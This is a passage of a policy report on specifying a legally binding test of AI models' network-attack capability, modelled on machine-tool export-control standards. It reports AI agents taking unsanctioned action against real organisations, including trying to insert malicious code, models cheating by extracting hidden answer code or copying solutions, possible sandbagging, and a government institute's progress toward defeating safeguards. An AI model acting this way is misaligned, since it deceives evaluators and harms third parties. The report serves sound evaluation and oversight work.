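| Item controlled | Safeguards during the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Off | Whoever holds the weights can run them without the developer's classifiers |
| A public online service | On, with attempts to get round them | Users face the safeguards, and some will attack them |
| A service for vetted users | As those users receive it | They may have access to abilities that the public does not |

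A control on weights would treat Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one item, while a control on services could require a licence for Mythos alone. For a control on services, it matters whether testers try to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's test of Fable 5 included no such attempts, so it shows how the product responds to a user who asks openly. Anthropic also reported that AISI, in a brief initial test, had made progress towards a general method of defeating the safeguards.

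"Safeguards off" needs a definition too. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and switching off a classifier leaves that training in place. A model that refuses to write an attack will fail the task even if it is capable of it. Anthropic therefore keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for some of its tests. A protocol for weights should require such a version, because fine-tuning can often remove refusals.

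Deciding how much internet access to allow during a test has been harder since July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of one AISI evaluation, AI agents used their access to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks. These controls are clearly necessary, but scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

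Epoch AI's Erdős test gives the model no internet access. Instead, the model gets mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. A second laboratory could use the same library years later, whereas the internet changes every day and may come to contain the answers. A cyber test could similarly supply a fixed collection of hacking tools. This would make the test less realistic but safer and easier to repeat.

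### Which version, and how much help

During training, developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and according to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A legal finding about "Mythos Preview" would therefore be ambiguous unless it named the checkpoint. Epoch AI's 3% figure for Astra likewise comes from a pre-release version.

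A hash identifies a model as a serial number identifies a machine tool. It is a short code calculated from the file of weights, and in practice it changes if any weight changes. The test report should state the hash and all the settings. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the laboratory also needs a way to confirm that the model it is testing has that hash.

The same trained weights can yield different capabilities, depending on what is added after training. By 2023, researchers had found that cheap additions such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning could improve results as much as a several-fold increase in training computation. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and raised its first-attempt success rate on a set of hacking challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%. Giving the original model a second attempt raised its success rate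 only to 3.0%.

A 5% threshold would control the fine-tuned weights but not the original ones. A test of weights should therefore allow fine-tuning, since anyone who obtains the weights can do it. The protocol could fix the amount of computation allowed, for example at 1% of that used to train the model, and supply the fine-tuning data. Otherwise, the result would depend on how much computation each laboratory was willing to use.

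The effort made by the tester's staff is harder to specify. Specialists can spend a day or six months improving prompts and tools, a process called elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that others could reproduce, and they describe the results as a lower bound. Epoch AI took a similar approach with another set of unsolved problems. It gives each model four runs with a standard set of tools, and hopes to try techniques from recent AI discoveries later (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

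A protocol could set a minimum number of staff days and list the methods that every laboratory must try, because a requirement to make "best efforts" would be too vague to enforce. It could also require the developer to hand over its best harness, since the developer's engineers will usually know the model best. The laboratory should still be free to use a better one.

The model itself might also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". This would have an effect similar to Mitutoyo's masking software. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. A laboratory could check for it by comparing results before and after fine-tuning, because a sudden large gain from very little training might mean that the model already had the ability.

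### What hardware practice offers

Control lists have three main ways to deal with an item whose performance depends on how someone sets it up.

| Rule | Hardware example | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Best configuration | Measuring machines, rated in the most accurate configuration the maker specifies | The highest score with any harness, settings and budget |
| Reference conditions | Fibres, tested at 23 °C and 50% humidity | One common harness and one budget, as in ARC Prize's Standard test |
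| As shipped | Computers whose spare capacity only the maker can enable | The product with its own harness and safeguards |

The as-shipped rule works for an online service as long as the provider keeps control of the safeguards and repeats the test whenever it changes them. It does not work for weights, because the recipient can change everything around them. Reference conditions make results repeatable, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that those results can be far below what a developer's own product achieves. Testing the best configuration comes closest to providing the information needed for a security control.

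Error compensation in machine tools raises the same difficulty. A buyer can enter corrections after delivery without changing the screw or the guides, much as someone can build a better harness for an old model without changing its weights.

But an engineer can calculate the limits of compensation. Corrections can at best remove all of the repeating error, and Wassenaar's repeatability thresholds apply to the scatter that remains.

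Nobody has found an equivalent of that scatter for an AI model. A test shows what the model did with the harnesses people tried, and no formula predicts what it would do with the best one, which may not exist yet. A score above the threshold is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a score below it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Later harnesses cannot change the amount of computation used to train the model, but that amount does not measure what the model can do.

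The hardware rules are still useful in combination. For machine tools, the Nuclear Suppliers Group fixes the temperature and power supply, which are not part of the machine, and requires testing with the compensation that the exporter will ship. An AI protocol could fix the budget, network access and available tools, and let the laboratory use the best harness it can find or build. Also testing each model on a common harness would allow comparisons between models and over time. ARC Prize has decided to publish clearly labelled results from both of its harnesses.

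Later improvements are a problem for any of these rules. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, claims that its harness achieved 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, a model whose official score is 30.16%. The claim is about the vendor's own product and needs independent checking. If it is roughly right, no reasonable safety margin around the official score would have covered the increase.

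If the developer still hosts the model, the solution is to repeat the test, as the machine-tool rules require for machine models just outside the limit. An eighteen-month interval would be too long because new harnesses appear every few months, so the protocol should also require a new test whenever someone publishes a large improvement. If anyone can download the weights, a new test could be used to warn potential victims, but not to recall the weights. Only the test before release can prevent their spread, so it deserves the largest budget and the most elicitation.

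## Fixing the tasks, the scoring and the pass rule

A micrometre is a millionth of a metre, and the metre is the distance light travels in a fixed fraction of a second. Neither definition depends on machine tools. If ISO withdrew every edition of ISO 230-2, a milling machine's table would still stop a certain distance from its target, and a better instrument would still measure that distance more accurately.

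"Cyber capability" has no definition of this kind. One laboratory might test it by having a model attack websites, and another by having it analyze compiled programs. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, and more careful testing wouldn't settle which laboratory was right, because the choice of tasks partly defines the measurand.

Some physical quantities also have no value apart from the test that measures them. The Rockwell hardness of steel, for example, depends on how deep a specified point sinks under a specified load. Engineers accept a number defined this way because it predicts how steel wears and cuts. The Dutch foundation that challenged the EU's cigarette test objected, in effect, that the test's results did not predict what smokers inhale.

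### Construct validity

Psychologists call abilities such as intelligence "constructs" because nobody can observe them directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies their methods to AI benchmarks. He points out that policymakers care about whether a model can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. "Construct validity" is the degree to which a test score is good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. A practical driving test has fairly high construct validity, much higher than a written test on road signs.

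AI benchmarks often do badly on this. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some tasks from whatever material was easy to obtain. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

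These percentages are rough. Two people reviewing the same article agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out tests that companies and governments write for themselves. Even so, a regulator should not assume that a well-known benchmark is good enough to put in a statute.

"The Last Ones", one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated networks, involves a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the network has no active defenders, and the test doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. Finishing the attack therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has got in, but not that it could take over a well-defended one, which is what OpenAI's "Critical" level is about.

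A low score can mislead too. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. The model got stuck on the network's ordinary computer systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The safest solution is to give the legal term a narrow meaning. Entry 2B001 sets its threshold on unidirectional positioning repeatability rather than "precision", and the governments that agreed on it had to decide separately that this quantity mattered. An AI entry could set its threshold on a "network-attack completion rate", defined as the share of runs a model completes on a specified set of networks. Its drafters would still have to explain why they expect that rate to indicate how dangerous a model is, but a laboratory applying the test would not have to decide what "cyber capability"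 means.

### Tasks with mistakes in them

A test also fails if its tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden automated tests check whether the change is correct. Three experts checked each problem before the set came out in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which one of its older models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers examined each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole set had serious faults that the original reviewers missed.

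The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the description. In one problem, a solution passes only if it contains a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.

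The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole benchmark. Those passes are weak evidence of skill. Faults can push a score in either direction, so a regulator can't correct for them by adding a few points.

Even mathematics problems with definite answers can contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human checking, the figure rose to 42%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12.

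If every one of those errors had left a wrong answer in the answer key, a model that solved all 350 problems would have scored 58%, and a law that applied to models scoring 60% or more would never have applied to any model. Epoch AI said in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Some of that increase presumably came from the corrections and not from better models.

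Developers competing for a high score complain when a test marks a correct answer wrong, but they would have a reason to keep quiet if a score above a legal threshold meant that they needed a licence. The regulator would therefore have to pay for its own audits and, judging by the OpenAI figures, three reviewers per task are not always enough.

### Contamination and secret tasks

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of a published test, a problem called contamination. To look for it, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to identify a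 setting that the hidden tests required.

A model can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

The tasks have to stay secret. Contamination from leaked tasks usually makes a model look more capable than it is. That would not help a developer trying to avoid a licence, but such a developer could train the model to fail the leaked tasks and little else.

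Keeping the tasks secret is hard to reconcile with the principle that people should be able to read the law that binds them. One possible compromise is to follow school examinations, where pupils know the syllabus and the marking scheme but not the questions. A regulator could publish the type, number and difficulty of the tasks, the scoring rules and some examples, and keep only the live tasks secret. FrontierMath already works roughly like this. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems, the full instructions to the model, the token limit and the version numbers of the mathematical software.

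In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also launched a testing programme with data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A laboratory could also publish a hash of its secret tasks before testing a model, then publish the tasks when it retires them. Anyone could then recalculate the hash to confirm that the laboratory hadn't changed the tasks. The hash wouldn't reveal mistakes in the tasks, and fewer people can find those mistakes while the tasks are secret. A developer that disputes a result should therefore be able to send an expert to inspect the tasks in confidence.

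No developer should have better access to the test problems than the others. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That may be acceptable for a research benchmark, but not for a test that determines a company's legal duties.

A secret test would still have the disadvantage that developers could not run it themselves. A machine-tool builder can run ISO 230-2 in its own factory and know whether it needs a licence before it contacts anyone. An AI developer could only estimate its result from practice tasks, and unless these closely matched the real tasks in difficulty, it would have little idea of its legal position until the laboratory reported.

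### What counts as a success

The same test runs can give quite different scores depending on whether the score counts steps completed or full attacks finished. In AISI's April 2026 tests on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and Opus 4.6 never finished it.

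Suppose a law set its threshold at 50%. Both models would meet it if the score were the average share of steps completed, with Opus 4.6 at exactly 50%, but neither would if the score were the share of complete attacks. The average captures more information from each run, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 2. But the early steps may mostly involve looking around the network, so a law about the damage from a successful attack should probably count complete attacks.

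METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a more elaborate score called the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

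To find the horizon, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with h = 8 hours and β = 1, p is 50% on an eight-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 25% on a 24-hour task.

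In June 2026, METR (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The test result depended heavily on how these attempts were treated.

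| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. If the legal threshold were 24 hours, the same runs would place the model outside the control under the first method and inside it under the other two.

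None of the three methods is suitable for a legal test. Counting cheating as failure favours a developer whose model cheats a lot, because every shortcut lowers the score. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although in a hacking test the shortcut may itself be a skilful attack. Repairing the fault that made the shortcut possible and running the task again would be better. This takes time, but the laboratory then measures the ability named in the law.

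### Problems with the calculation

The time horizon also depends on how METR fits the curve. The old calculation contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected this mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Machine-tool figures changed in a similar way when ISO deliberately replaced 3s with 2s.

METR then tried other reasonable calculations and found that a model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, although it failed some very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks make the curve fall more slowly, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A score used in law should never go down because a model did better, which rules out this version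 of the time horizon.

The test also has too few long tasks. In the January 2026 edition (METR, 2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. No task takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

With so few tasks, a handful can determine the result. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects that the model is very good at the optimisation problems common among the published tasks. Training on these tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done so.

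AISI also has too few long tasks. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six of its shorter cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI therefore can't tell how far above that level the model is.

A threshold test only needs to be accurate near the threshold, just as a nurse's thermometer doesn't have to be accurate at 60 °C. Most of the tasks should therefore be about as hard as the level the law sets. This is a good reason to write a new test for a legal threshold instead of borrowing an index that researchers designed to track progress over many years.

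### When an index changes version

For its January 2026 edition, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It then retested 14 earlier models. The table shows four of the results, which predate the March correction. The last column applies a hypothetical three-hour threshold.

| Model | Old edition | New edition | Change | Above three hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | No, then no |
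| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% | No, then no |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | No, then yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | Yes, then yes |

GPT-5 would have come under control because METR changed its tasks, although the model had not changed. The machine-tool conversion of 2012 used a factor of 0.75, which worked for some machines and not for others. No single factor could convert METR's old scores to new ones, because some scores went up and others went down. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new set measures a slightly different quantity.

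An AI index therefore needs a dated reference at least as much as ISO 230-2 does. Before adopting a new edition, the regime should compare it with the old one on existing models, as it could with machine tools. It would have to do this promptly, while those models are still available. METR couldn't retest some older models because their developers had withdrawn them, and unlike machine-tool readings, a model's recorded answers can't be reused when the questions change.

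### How many runs are enough

Chance also affects the range results. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint in April.

Suppose again that the law applies to models that complete at least 50% of runs. Ten runs are too few to settle whether it applies to the newer checkpoint or to either of the other two models. The newer checkpoint scored above the threshold and the others scored below it, but a model with a long-term completion rate of 50% could easily finish three or six runs out of ten. The exact 95% interval, which contains the long-term rates compatible with a result, is about 7 to 65% for 3 out of 10 and about 26 to 88% for 6 out of 10. Both intervals include 50%.

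They don't even prove that the newer checkpoint is better. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

Statisticians can calculate in advance how many runs a test needs. Suppose that the government has to show that a model's true rate is above 50%, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding this when the rate is exactly 50%. It also wants an 80% chance of catching a model whose true rate is 60%. The approximate number of runs is

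n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 150, and it falls quickly for models further from the threshold.

| True completion rate | Runs needed to show that it is above 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 |
| 60% | About 150 |
| 70% | About 40 |
| 80% | About 15 |

With only ten runs, the same standard of proof would require nine successes. A model with a true success rate of 60% would reach nine or more less than 5% of the time.

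A laboratory would save money by starting with 40 runs and doing more only if the result were close. The protocol would have to set the rules for stopping, because a laboratory free to stop at any time could wait for a convenient result. JMTBA's rule about which set of readings to use solves the same problem for machine tools.

Running a test more times on one network gives more information about that network, but none about other networks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates two quantities that testers often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

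If a model always solves 60 of a test's 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, and repeating the test adds no information. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of those the test could have included, so the model's generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70%. Real results partly follow this pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

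Choosing between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. In *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST doesn't prescribe either quantity, but it wants evaluators to state which one they are reporting. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

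Benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of tasks is probably the better choice for a legal threshold, because it gives a narrower interval and treats every developer alike. But the result strictly applies only to those tasks, so the people who write them have to make the set varied enough to represent the danger. Running one network 150 times would not provide that variety.

Repeating the test cannot remove every source of error, because a model, unlike a machine tool, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

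### A specimen clause and annex

The following clause and test annex illustrate how much a drafter would have to specify for two laboratories to have a reasonable chance of reaching the same result. No government has proposed them, and the figures are examples.

A sample control-list entry would cover the parameters ("weights") of any AI model with a "network-attack completion rate" of 50% or more, determined under the Network Attack Test Annex, edition of 1 January 2027. A technical note would define that rate as the share of runs in which the model, without human help, takes full control of a simulated company network specified in that edition. Later editions would not apply until the participating states adopted them.

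| Item | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Model under test | The laboratory tests the exact file of weights that the developer intends to export and records its hash. |
| Safeguards | The developer supplies a version without classifiers or trained refusals, and the laboratory records the hash of that version too. |
| Fine-tuning | The laboratory fine-tunes the model on the training data supplied with the Annex, using 1% of the computation that trained the model. |
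| Harness | The laboratory spends at least 60 staff days on prompts and tools. It compares its best harness with the developer's on ten practice networks and uses the better one for every run. |
| Budget | Each run ends after 100 million tokens or 72 hours, whichever comes first. |
| Surroundings | The model has the fixed set of hacking tools listed in the Annex and no internet access. It starts with an ordinary employee's account. |
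| Tasks | The test uses 40 different networks with active defences. Each takes a human expert between 15 and 25 hours, based on timed attempts by at least two people. |
| Checking the tasks | Six experts who did not design a network examine it before use. The laboratory replaces any network on which a valid attack fails to register. |
| Secrecy | The laboratory publishes the ten practice networks and a hash of the 40 live ones. It publishes the live networks when it retires them. |
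| Number of runs | The model attempts each network four times, which makes 160 runs. |
| Scoring | A run counts as complete if the model retrieves a code from the last server. Partial progress does not count. |
| Shortcuts | Two reviewers read the record of every completed run. If the model got the code through a fault in the test software, the laboratory repairs the fault and repeats all runs on that network. |
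| Interrupted runs | If the laboratory's equipment fails, it repeats the run. If the model stops early, the run counts as incomplete. |
| Pass rule | The weights need a licence unless the model completes 69 runs or fewer. |
| Report | The laboratory reports the result for each network, the total and its 95% interval, and keeps all records for ten years. |
| Disputes | An expert chosen by the developer may inspect the live networks in confidence within 30 days of the result. |
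| Period of validity | The result lasts six months. It ends sooner if a published harness raises any model's completion rate on the practice networks by 10 percentage points or more. |
| New editions | Before adopting a new edition, the participating states test at least 20 models under both editions and publish the results. |

The pass rule sets the limit at 69 completed runs out of 160, well below half, because it places the burden of proof on the developer. A model with a true completion rate of 50% would complete 69 runs or fewer only about 5% of the time, so few models at the threshold would escape control by luck. However, about 19% of models with a true rate of 40% would also need a licence. If the government had to prove its case, control would start at 91 completed runs, and about 19% of models with a true rate of 60% would escape. The stricter rule seems right for model weights,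 since nobody can recall them after export and later harnesses may raise the completion rate.

The full test could use up to 16 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million, that would cost $80,000, a small sum for a company that trains such models. Designing 40 realistic networks, timing experts on each and replacing the whole set whenever it leaked would probably cost far more.

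## Who would maintain an AI test protocol

For machine-tool controls, an ISO subcommittee, TC 39/SC 2, writes the test, the states in the export-control regime choose the limit, and national authorities decide whether to accept an exporter's result. An AI capability test would need the same work, plus some that machine tools never required, such as keeping the tasks secret.

The subcommittee's members include countries that restrict trade with one another. When TU Dresden (2023) hosted a week of its meetings, delegates came from nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan. *Standards for machine tools, an update* (Knapp, 2017) lists Russia and Iran among the members of its parent committee. Engineers from countries that cannot freely buy the best machines can therefore help write the test that identifies those machines. This seems to cause little trouble, probably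 because the engineers discuss only how to measure a machine, and governments decide elsewhere which machines to control. The cover of ISO's 2011 draft merely notes that national regulations may one day refer to the standard.

A committee also needs a secretariat to organise its work. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) was the secretariat in 2011. At one time NIST, the US government's measurement institute, did the secretariat's work in its manufacturing laboratory, which had long studied machine-tool accuracy. Knapp's overview lists Austria and the Netherlands next to the subcommittee, so they had probably taken over the secretariat and the chair by 2017.

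Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is the computer rating that the United States and Japan brought to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The US advisory committee that developed the formula also drafted the guide to using it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The committee included industry members, who therefore helped write the rule for rating their own products. This was tolerable because anyone with a data sheet could check the result. Outsiders could not check an AI test with secret tasks this way, so they would have to trust its developers more.

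### Six jobs

| Job | Who does it for machine tools | What an AI test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | The ISO subcommittee | Rules on harnesses, budgets and safeguards |
| Holding secret tasks | Nobody, because the test has no secrets | A store of unpublished tasks |
| Running tests | Usually the builder | An outside laboratory, because the developer may want a low score |
| Accrediting laboratories | Nobody, though Japan requires builders to have a compliance programme | Proof that a laboratory can draw out a model's abilities and contain it |
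| Revising editions | The ISO subcommittee | Regular replacement of tasks |
| Converting thresholds | The regimes | New tests of existing models under both editions |

One organisation should not do all six jobs. If the body that wrote the tasks also ran the tests and set the limit, it could make the control stricter or looser without any outsider noticing.

Existing candidates include the standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which writes international AI standards, and its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. AISI in the United Kingdom and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are government institutes that test models, and both belong to an international network. METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize are independent non-profits. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, is a consortium with many industry members. States could also create a new treaty body.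 The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Speed | Independence from developers | Access to models | Secrecy | Acceptance by rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |
| JTC 21 | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| CAISI and AISI | Good | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Network of institutes | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| METR, Epoch AI, ARC Prize | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
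| MLCommons | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| New treaty body | Poor at first | Good | Depends on the treaty | Good | Good |

### How often the test must change

ISO has revised ISO 230-2 every eight or nine years. The vote on the 2011 draft ran for five months, and the new edition came out two years after the vote closed.

AI tests become outdated much faster. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. That took about 14 months, roughly a seventh of the time between two editions of ISO 230-2.

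However, saturation matters less for a legal threshold than for a ranking. If every new model scores well above the limit, the test still gives the right result, since they all need a licence. A legal test needs updating mainly because tasks leak, testers find mistakes in them or better harnesses appear. None of these requires redefining the measurand or changing the pass rule.

A protocol could therefore have two timetables. The rules would stay fixed for two or three years in a dated edition, and the holder of the secret tasks would replace them every six months. Each new set would have to be as hard as the old one, which the holder could check by running a few reference models on both. Suppose a reference model completes 80 of 160 runs on the old set and 110 on the new one. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 17, so the new set is almost certainly easier and needs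 correcting before use.

### Standards committees

SC 42 has the widest membership of the existing candidates, and both the United States and China take part. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems but contains no test of what a model can do. JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act and missed the European Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

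Neither committee could keep test tasks secret, because drafts circulate among national standards bodies and their experts. But they could usefully standardise vocabulary and the format of test reports, which change slowly and can be defined without access to models.

### Government institutes

CAISI and AISI already test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, and governments are used to protecting sensitive information. But rival states are unlikely to accept either body as a neutral tester. The US Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, the Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

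An institute can also write a test and let others run it. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced such an arrangement with CAISI's predecessor. Scale AI and the institute would develop tests jointly, and developers could have Scale AI test a model once and share the result with institutes in other countries. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. An accredited laboratory can therefore lose its independence suddenly, and the rules should require suspending its accreditation when that happens.

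The institutes formed their international network in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network has run several joint testing exercises. In the first, experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. The experts found that small differences in method could affect the results. The second exercise tested two models in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information and how well they performed cyber tasks.

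The finding about small differences matters most for a legal test. It came from cooperative researchers who were testing the same model, with no licence depending on the result. The network is the natural place to find out which details a protocol must specify, although it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

### Private evaluators

METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize can revise a test in months because they don't need the agreement of dozens of countries. In MLCommons' MLPerf benchmarks for AI hardware, companies run the tests themselves and competitors review the submissions. This check is useful because competitors have a reason to expose an inflated score. Under a legal threshold, they would also have a reason to expose a suspiciously low one. But all developers would gain from a test that was too hard for their models to pass, so they should not control its design.

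Independence is hard to achieve. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed other significant commercial ties with the companies they assess.

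Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for a time. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made a voluntary pledge to admit them. Both companies also signed a White House accord that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

The companies then bargained over who would control the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

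On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly, but cannot veto the findings. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. That condition would make a legal test useless, because a developer could suppress any result that subjected its model to controls.

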